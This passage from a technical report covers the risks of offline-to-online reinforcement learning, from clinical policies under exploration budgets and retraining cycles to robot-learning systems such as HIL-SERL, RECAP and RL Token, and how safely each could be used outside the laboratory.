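| About equal | Either | 2 of 8 |
| Policy clearly worse than the records | The records | 19 of 23 |

The prediction was right in 45 cases and completely wrong in three. The poor result in the middle row is less serious than it looks, because the two approaches differed only slightly in six of the eight cases.

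Discarding the records did the most damage when the policy was worse than the records. In a typical example, the program's errors on the old data grew enormously within 100,000 steps, and its Q-values for that data diverged. In 13 of the 23 cases in this group, the best way to use the records was to discard the trained network and train a new one from random parameters on the old and new data together. A hospital could not do this with a program that was treating patients, but a developer could do it away from the ward.

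One reason for starting again is that long offline training can leave a network less able to learn. *Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that this ability kept declining after offline performance had stopped improving. Policies trained for one or two million steps improved little when they began learning online. The paper proposes training a new network to copy the old policy, which keeps the behaviour but restores the ability to learn.

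A practical weakness of the rule from Li and colleagues is that the developer has to know how well the policy performs. Li and colleagues could measure this by running the policy in a simulator. When they used the program's Q-values instead, the rule's advice was completely wrong in 30% of cases. A hospital would have to rely on off-policy evaluation or a trial to find out which row of the table applies.

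The best choice also depends on whether a developer cares more about the final result or the worst performance along the way. A popular precaution is a warm-up, in which the frozen policy collects some live data before updates begin. Li and colleagues found that warm-ups led to better performance than continued pessimism in 27 of 32 cases where the policy was better than the records. Cho and colleagues found that warm-ups did not reliably prevent an early collapse. These findings can both be true, and Li and colleagues note that pessimism limits the early drop better. For a hospital, limiting that drop may matter more than how good the policy eventually becomes.

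Sometimes privacy rules, licences or storage costs prevent the developer from keeping the records. A company that trained a policy on one hospital's data might have to delete the data before installing the policy elsewhere. Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Freeze, Don't Clone*, using programs with two parts. A behaviour model, trained by cloning, proposes actions like those in the records, and a Q-function helps to choose among them.

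Many such programs keep cloning after release, but with the old records gone, they can copy only their own behaviour. If a program has recently favoured two doses out of 25, its behaviour model learns to propose mostly those two. The new data then contain little else, and the Q-function loses the examples it needs to tell good doses from bad ones. Islam and colleagues traced this loop in detail and found that neither a weaker nor a stronger cloning objective prevented it.

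Their remedy is to freeze the behaviour model and update only the parts that choose among its proposals. The table shows how final success rates in two tasks depended on when cloning stopped during a million steps of live learning.

| Cloning stopped after | Moving two cubes | Ant-like robot playing football |
|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 200,000 steps | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| 500,000 steps | 0.53 | 0.50 |
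| 800,000 steps | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.19 |

Freezing the behaviour model helped across 35 tasks and worked with records of people operating simulated robot arms. It failed when the model was too simple. Suppose half of doctors give a patient one litre of fluid and the other half give three. A model that can represent only a single bell curve will mostly output two litres, which no doctor chose, and freezing it preserves the mistake. More flexible models can output one litre or three.

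A frozen behaviour model also can't propose treatments that were missing from the records. Islam and colleagues accept that the model may have to change if the environment changes a great deal. The study with the 24 recovery times also suggests that staying close to the records helps only while they still describe the environment in which the policy works. In four pairs of policies, the more pessimistic policy scored 86 on average after fine-tuning on the original task, and the more optimistic one scored 57. When the researchers changed the task, the pessimistic policies averaged 34 and the optimistic ones 68.

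### Updating continuously

The simplest way to adapt a released policy is to update it after every decision or every night. The policy learns fastest this way, but each new version acts before anyone has tested it. Early drops in performance occur under this arrangement, and anchoring, Jump-Start and Marvel are all meant to make it less dangerous.

None of the fine-tuning experiments above involved patients. The best real-world evidence comes from HeartSteps and Oralytics, where the algorithms were simpler and a bad message did little harm. Continuous updating suits systems like these, as long as the old policy stays available as a fallback.

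### Exploring within a budget

A compromise is to let the program explore until its total expected harm reaches a fixed limit, and then hand control to a trusted policy. *Uniformly Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2021) sets a separate limit for each patient. Earlier methods limited the average loss across patients, so a program that treated many patients well could then do much more harm to one without exceeding the limit.

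If $\bar\pi$ is the trusted policy and $\eta$ the budget, the limit is

$$\sum_t \max\{V^{\bar\pi}(s_t)-Q^{\bar\pi}(s_t,a_t),\,0\}\;\le\;\eta.$$

Each term is the loss from taking the action $a_t$ and then returning to the trusted policy, compared with following the trusted policy all along. A good action earns no credit, so later successes can't offset earlier risks. After each patient, the program uses all the data so far to update the trusted policy, which raises the standard as it learns.

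Suppose the budget is a loss of four percentage points of survival. One exploratory dose lowers survival by one point and the next by 1.5, for a total of 2.5. Once the total passes two points, half the budget, the trusted policy takes over for the rest of the stay. The other half is a reserve in case the last exploratory dose causes a large loss.

If the program always explored at the start of a stay, it would learn nothing about later decisions. So it records the patient's condition when exploration stops, treats the next patient with the trusted policy until that patient reaches the same condition, and then resumes exploring. This combines exploration from several patients into one full course.

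The guarantee depends on assumptions that intensive care doesn't meet. It assumes that no single action uses up more than half the budget, but one bad dose can kill a patient. It also assumes that every policy can reach every condition from every other, which is impossible once a patient has died. The margins of error are also too wide. With 750 patient groups, 14 examples of each dose in each group and 10,000 patients, the formula in the proof gives a margin of about 2,700 on a scale from 0 to 18. The program would have to assume that any exploratory dose had used up the budget, so it could try only one per patient. A developer could use narrower margins, but would lose the guarantee.

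Xu and colleagues tested the method in a sepsis simulation built from intensive-care records. It stayed within the budget "most of the time", while two other exploring programs exceeded it much more often. In simulated HIV treatment, it did about as well as an ordinary exploring program, with far fewer violations. These improvements are useful, but the sepsis simulator could contain all the same errors as the records, including any confounding.

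Setting a budget also means accepting harm. Four percentage points for each of 1,000 patients allows up to 40 expected deaths, so a hospital that wouldn't accept those deaths in a trial shouldn't accept them here. A budget makes more sense where mistakes are reversible and quickly visible. For example, a heating controller on an ordinary hospital ward could cause discomfort up to a small daily limit and then return to the old settings.

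Later methods vary the design. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) also sets a limit for every episode, and can use records from a safe but unknown policy as the standard. Cai, Zhang and Wang completely separate the two jobs in *Provably Safe Offline-to-Online RL*, where a learner optimizes for reward and a guardian corrects its actions to fit safety rules.

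### Retraining in cycles

The most cautious way to adapt is Lange's growing batch, in which a frozen policy stays in use while the developer retrains a copy offline on the old and new records. The copy replaces the frozen policy only after passing fresh tests and a silent run. Robot developers use similar cycles in training methods such as RECAP.

Wang and colleagues note that robotics researchers have tried collecting data with a stable policy and then making many updates at once, but that this alone doesn't fully prevent drops in performance. With this cycle, a version that collapses during retraining can still fail a test before it treats anyone. This protection depends on the quality of the test, and off-policy evaluation could miss a small decline.

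Retraining cycles are slow, and the policy's own advice narrows the range of data for training the next version. Doctors add some variety when they reject the advice, but they may do so for reasons that nobody recorded.

Randomising one decision, such as whether to start vasopressors early, would give better data. With 10,000 patients a year and a death rate of about 20%, it would measure the difference in death rates to within about 1.6 percentage points, but it would test only one decision a year.

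The choice between the three approaches, like the decision to experiment at all, depends mainly on what harm a bad action can do before someone corrects it.

| Worst likely result of a bad action | Suitable way to adapt | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A nuisance or small expense | Continuous updating, with the old policy as a fallback | Walking reminders for healthy adults |
| Limited, reversible harm that shows up quickly | Exploration within a budget, under a protocol | Heating on an ordinary ward |
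| Serious or irreversible harm | Retraining in cycles, with tests before each release | Sepsis treatment |

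## How robots keep learning after offline training

Several research groups now let real robots continue learning by trial and error after training on recorded demonstrations. Sergey Levine co-wrote three of the main papers on this approach. He also co-wrote the 2020 tutorial that ruled out using a partially trained policy to treat patients. The two positions are compatible because a robot's mistakes in folding a T-shirt don't hurt anyone.

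### HIL-SERL

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system that learns a task on a real robot arm in one to two and a half hours. It starts with a network that can already process images and with 20 to 30 demonstrations by a person steering the arm. The robot then practises, and a person can take over at any moment with a hand-held controller. Half of each training batch comes from the demonstrations and half from practice.

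The robots learned to fit a timing belt, assemble parts of a computer and knock a single block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. They succeeded almost every time on nearly all the tasks. Their success rates were on average about twice those of robots trained by imitation learning on the same amount of human data, and they worked 1.8 times as fast. Tech Briefs reports that the study appeared in *Science Robotics*.

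HIL-SERL's policy has learned very little at first, so the arm has to be safe even when it moves at random. For tasks that involve contact, Luo and colleagues used a controller that pulls the arm towards a target position like a spring, and they limited how far the target could be from the arm. If the spring has a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and the target is never more than a centimetre away, the arm pushes with at most about 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a litre of water. For fast tasks, the software commanded forces directly instead.

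### Rounds of practice with RECAP

RECAP, which the company Physical Intelligence introduced in November 2025, starts with far more recorded experience. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) used it to train $\pi^*_{0.6}$, a model that controls two robot arms based on camera images and an instruction, such as a request for an espresso. In its announcement, Physical Intelligence (2025) explains that a robot trained only to copy people can fairly easily succeed half the time, but compounding errors keep it from succeeding consistently.

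The method has four steps, and the last two can repeat:

1. The researchers pre-train the model with offline RL on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and many types of robot.
2. They fine-tune it to copy demonstrations of one particular task.
3. The robot attempts the task, and people label each attempt a success or a failure. In some attempts, an operator takes over remotely when the robot makes a mistake and shows it how to recover.
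4. The researchers retrain the model on the demonstrations, the attempts and the corrections.

To learn from its own attempts, the model needs to know which actions helped. RECAP therefore trains a separate value function, $V$, to predict the rest of the score. Each step costs one point and a failed attempt costs a large extra penalty, so for an attempt that will succeed, $V$ is minus the number of steps remaining. During practice, RECAP scores an action by its *advantage*,

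$$A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{49} r_{t+k} + V(o_{t+50}) - V(o_t),$$

where $o_t$ is what the robot observes at step $t$. Fifty steps take one second. If the estimated time remaining falls from 3,000 steps to 2,900 during that second, the advantage is $-50-2{,}900+3{,}000=50$, so the robot made faster progress than expected. If it rises to 3,100 because the robot crumpled a folded shirt, the advantage is −150.

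The model trains on both good and bad actions, each with a text label that marks its advantage as positive or negative. When the model controls the robot, the label is always positive, which steers it towards the better actions. Typically about 40% of the robot's practice data gets the positive label. Operators' corrections always get the positive label, although Amin and colleagues acknowledge that operators don't always act optimally.

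RECAP's value function predicts the results of the behaviour in the data. RECAP never searches for the unrecorded action with the highest estimated value, so it avoids the overestimation that makes ordinary Q-learning fail on fixed records. Amin and colleagues accept that a Q-function could in principle allow more improvement, but they found this approach simpler and very reliable.

The table shows how much practice each task involved. Throughput is the number of successful attempts per hour.

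| Task | Time limit | Practice data | Result of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 200 seconds | 300 unaided attempts in each of two rounds | Throughput up 50%, success above 90% |
| Folding mixed laundry, tested on button-up shirts | 500 seconds | 450 unaided attempts and 287 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved |
| Making a double espresso | 200 seconds | 414 unaided attempts and 429 with corrections | Throughput more than doubled, failures roughly halved, success above 90% |
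| Assembling and labelling boxes | 600 seconds | 600 unaided attempts and 360 with corrections in each of two rounds | Throughput doubled in the second round, about 90% success at folding and labelling |

These gains are relative to the model after offline pre-training and demonstrations, so they measure what practice added. The earlier stages also helped, since a model pre-trained with offline RL and then fine-tuned on demonstrations did better than one that had only learned by imitation.

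In the version of their paper for the 2026 Robotics: Science and Systems conference, Amin and colleagues tested separately how much the robot's own attempts helped. On the T-shirt task, a model trained only on demonstrations and corrections had lower throughput than one that also learned from unaided attempts. Corrections help with big mistakes, but they can't easily make a robot faster once it works almost as fast as the operator. Two established RL methods given the same data barely improved on the starting model, so the learning method also mattered.

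Practice can also remove a particular fault. In one test, the robot had to fold a shirt with the collar centred and facing up, starting from a position in which it often failed. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it succeeded 97% of the time.

Box assembly got slower in the first round, then faster in the second. The initial slowdown resembles the early drops in simulated fine-tuning, but the robot's success rate rose in both rounds.

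RECAP learns from live trial and error, but the model doesn't change while the robot's arms are moving. A hospital might use the same cycle of retraining and release. Each retraining took about 200 hours of computing time on a high-end graphics processor. Each one started from the original pre-trained model, which kept errors from building up over successive rounds.

### Adjusting a frozen model with RL Token

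Retraining a model with billions of parameters after every attempt would be too slow. Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, instead freeze the large model and let a small policy adjust its movements. They first fine-tune the large model on one to ten hours of demonstrations and add a network that compresses its internal representation of the scene into a short list of numbers, the RL token. The small policy receives the token and the large model's proposed movement, $\tilde a$, and chooses a movement $a$ to minimise

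$$-Q(x,a)+\beta\,\lVert a-\tilde a\rVert^2 .$$

$Q$ estimates how likely the movement is to lead to success, slightly discounted for delay, and $x$ combines the token with the positions of the robot's joints or hands. The second term penalises departures from the proposal.

Suppose the estimate rises by two points for every millimetre the gripper moves to the left. At $\beta=1$ the best adjustment is one millimetre, and at $\beta=2$ it is half a millimetre. But if an error in the Q-function makes the estimate rise by 20 points per millimetre, the policy will move ten millimetres at $\beta=1$. The penalty keeps the policy near the pre-trained behaviour only while the estimates are reasonable, so it can't replace a physical limit on force or distance.

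The small policy learns while the robot practises. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports hundreds of updates per second. The large model handles the easy parts of the task, and a human operator decides when to hand over to the small policy for the 5 to 20 seconds that require the most precision. The operator can also take over to correct the robot, and labels every attempt a success or a failure. To run the robot without an operator, the researchers can train the large model to predict when to hand over.

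Xu and colleagues tested the method on driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, and plugging in an Ethernet cable and a charger. Training took 400 to 1,000 attempts per task and produced 15 minutes to five hours of robot data. The robots completed the most precise part of the tasks up to three times as fast as before, and success on the screw task rose from 20% to 65%.

The Ethernet task took two hours in total, most of it spent resetting the equipment. The trained robot's median time for the insertion was 1.3 seconds, compared with 2.9 for people operating the robot remotely and 4.6 for the original model. The robot also learned to press on the connector and wiggle it, which nobody had demonstrated. This is useful with a cable, but the reward depended only on success, not on how hard the robot pressed.

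Removing the penalty for departing from the original model hurt performance more than any other change the researchers tried. When they kept the penalty but hid the proposed movement from the small policy, the policy eventually did just as well on the Ethernet task but failed much more often while learning. Comparing only finished policies would not reveal that difference, which could matter a great deal where failures are dangerous.

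HIL-SERL failed to learn the Ethernet task when given the same amount of data. Xu and colleagues attribute this to their robot making 50 decisions a second instead of 10, and to the lack of a box limiting its movements. HIL-SERL's short training times therefore depended partly on a restricted workspace, which also made practice safer.

### How much practice offline supervision saves

A robot that starts with a good policy may still learn inefficiently from practice. In *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026) compared several ways of combining demonstrations with online RL on a simulated robot. In the most successful one, a penalty kept the policy close to an imitation-trained policy for the first 100,000 steps, then faded to zero by step 300,000. The table shows success rates in scenes like those used for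 training and in scenes with unfamiliar objects, instructions or positions.

| Training | Online steps | Familiar scenes | Changed scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | None | 82% | 62% |
| Ordinary online RL | 1 million | 75% | 64% |
| Online RL starting from the imitation policy | 1 million | 87% | 69% |
| Online RL held close to the imitation policy | 1 million | 93% | 77% |
| Ordinary online RL | 2 million | 92% | 77% |

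Temporarily keeping the policy close to the imitation policy halved the practice needed. Starting from the imitation policy without this constraint helped much less. But each attempt lasted 80 steps, so even a million steps is 12,500 attempts, more than ten times as many as RL Token used on a real robot. The study also ran most methods only twice.

Learning is more complicated for physical robots because their practice data include attempts that a person rescued. Suppose a phone is slipping from a robot's grip. The robot saves the phone 20% of the time by itself and 95% of the time with an operator's help. If the operator steps in half the time, about 58% of the recorded cases end well. A value function trained on whole attempts could then treat a slipping phone as fairly safe, and this error would matter most when the robot works without an operator.

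*ALOE* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for robots that pack and assemble phones, fold laundry and sort products. When a robot is about to drop or damage a phone, an operator takes over. The system ends the robot's attempt there, labels it a failure, and stores the operator's recovery as separate data. ALOE then trains Q-functions to estimate how well the task would go if the current policy, rather than the operator, chose the next movements. To be cautious, it uses the lowest estimate.

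ALOE had the highest success rate in all four tasks, and operators had to step in less often as the robots improved. The evidence that each part of the method helps is weaker. On laundry, the full method succeeded 58.7% of the time, compared with 45.0% for a version that learned only from how whole attempts turned out. With 60 trials each, that gap could be due to chance.

### Why these failures are acceptable

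These experiments show that live learning can be acceptable, but not that the algorithms have become safe. HIL-SERL's robots could explore with random movements because a bad one could do little harm.

The arms in the RECAP experiments stood in a fixed place and handled clothes, cardboard and coffee equipment. If the moving parts of such an arm and its load weigh five kilograms and travel at half a metre per second, their kinetic energy is about 0.6 joules. A machine with two tonnes of moving parts at the same speed has 250 joules, 400 times as much.

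Failures are also easy to undo. An operator can put another shirt on the table or throw away a bent box, and the next attempt starts from nearly the same position. The result of each attempt is known within minutes.

A supervisor can help with mistakes that develop slowly, such as a loosening grip, but can't prevent every accident. If the supervisor needs one second to notice a problem and take over, the trained robot will have nearly finished plugging in the Ethernet cable. Limits on force and movement have to protect against accidents during that second. They also work when the supervisor is distracted, but a limit low enough to protect a person may be too low for some tasks.

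### Heavy machinery, surgery and crowded homes

Outside the laboratory, some of these protections disappear, and which ones depends on the setting.

| Protection | Heavy machinery | Surgery | Crowded home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light objects and low forces | Lost, because the load alone can crush someone | Forces are low, but even a small one can tear tissue | Kept for laundry, lost for knives and boiling water |
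| Failures that people can undo | Lost if a load falls or a structure collapses | Often lost, because nobody can take back a cut | Kept for a dropped shirt, lost if a child is hurt |
| A supervisor who can take over | Available, but the machine may take too long to stop | Available, but perhaps with only a fraction of a second to react | Usually lost, because no trained operator is watching |
| A restricted workspace | Available if a fence keeps people out | Of limited use, because the patient is inside the workspace | Lost, because people and pets walk through it |

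Heavy machinery is easier to make safe for practice than surgical or household robots. An excavator can learn to dig on an empty site behind a fence, where its worst mistake would be expensive but wouldn't hurt anyone. A surgical robot can practise on artificial tissue, and a household robot in a mock apartment.

Even after this kind of practice, the place where a robot is used can differ from the place where it trained. Amin and colleagues tested each robot in the setting where it had practised, and collected the box data in a working factory. A surgical robot that has practised only on artificial tissue will meet bleeding and unusual anatomy for the first time in a patient. Its developer would be wise to freeze the policy before it operates on patients and rely on staged testing, with a surgeon in control.

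Whether a home robot should keep learning by trial and error may depend on the task. A robot with a light arm and a strict force limit could reasonably keep learning to fold clothes on a table while an adult watches, but it should not experiment with carrying hot soup past a toddler. Physical Intelligence's robot folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, which is good evidence of reliability at that task, but not of safety around children.

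### What the studies count

The RECAP paper (Amin and colleagues) and the RL Token paper (Xu and colleagues) mainly report success rates and speed. Neither gives a count of injuries, near misses or damaged objects, so readers can't tell whether these were rare. *ReF-HIL* (2026), which describes a more recent method that begins with 20 demonstrations and continues with human corrections, also measures how much people intervene.

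A failure rate is a poor measure of safety because it counts slow attempts as well as harmful ones. In the espresso task, an attempt fails if the robot spills the coffee or takes longer than 200 seconds. In box assembly, most failures came from running out of time. A policy could therefore halve its failures by working faster, even if it spilled more often.

RECAP's reward has the same weakness as that of the warehouse robot that lost points for hitting people. It penalizes serving coffee late as much as scalding someone's hand, so enough extra speed can outweigh the penalty for an injury. Separate limits on spills and collisions would prevent this.

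The number of attempts is also too small to judge the risk of rare injuries well. If nobody was hurt in the 843 espresso attempts used for practice, the true injury rate could still be as high as one in 280 at 95% confidence, assuming the attempts were independent. At that rate, a café selling 200 drinks a day would have an injury about every day and a half. The estimate applies only to practice conditions, where an operator watched some of the attempts.

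Operators already take over when something is about to go wrong, so researchers could provide better evidence with little extra work by recording whether each takeover prevented damage, prevented an injury or merely helped a robot that was stuck. This would give them a record of near misses from the same practice sessions. Contact forces and broken parts would also be worth publishing, especially for robots that learn to complete tasks by pushing and wiggling.
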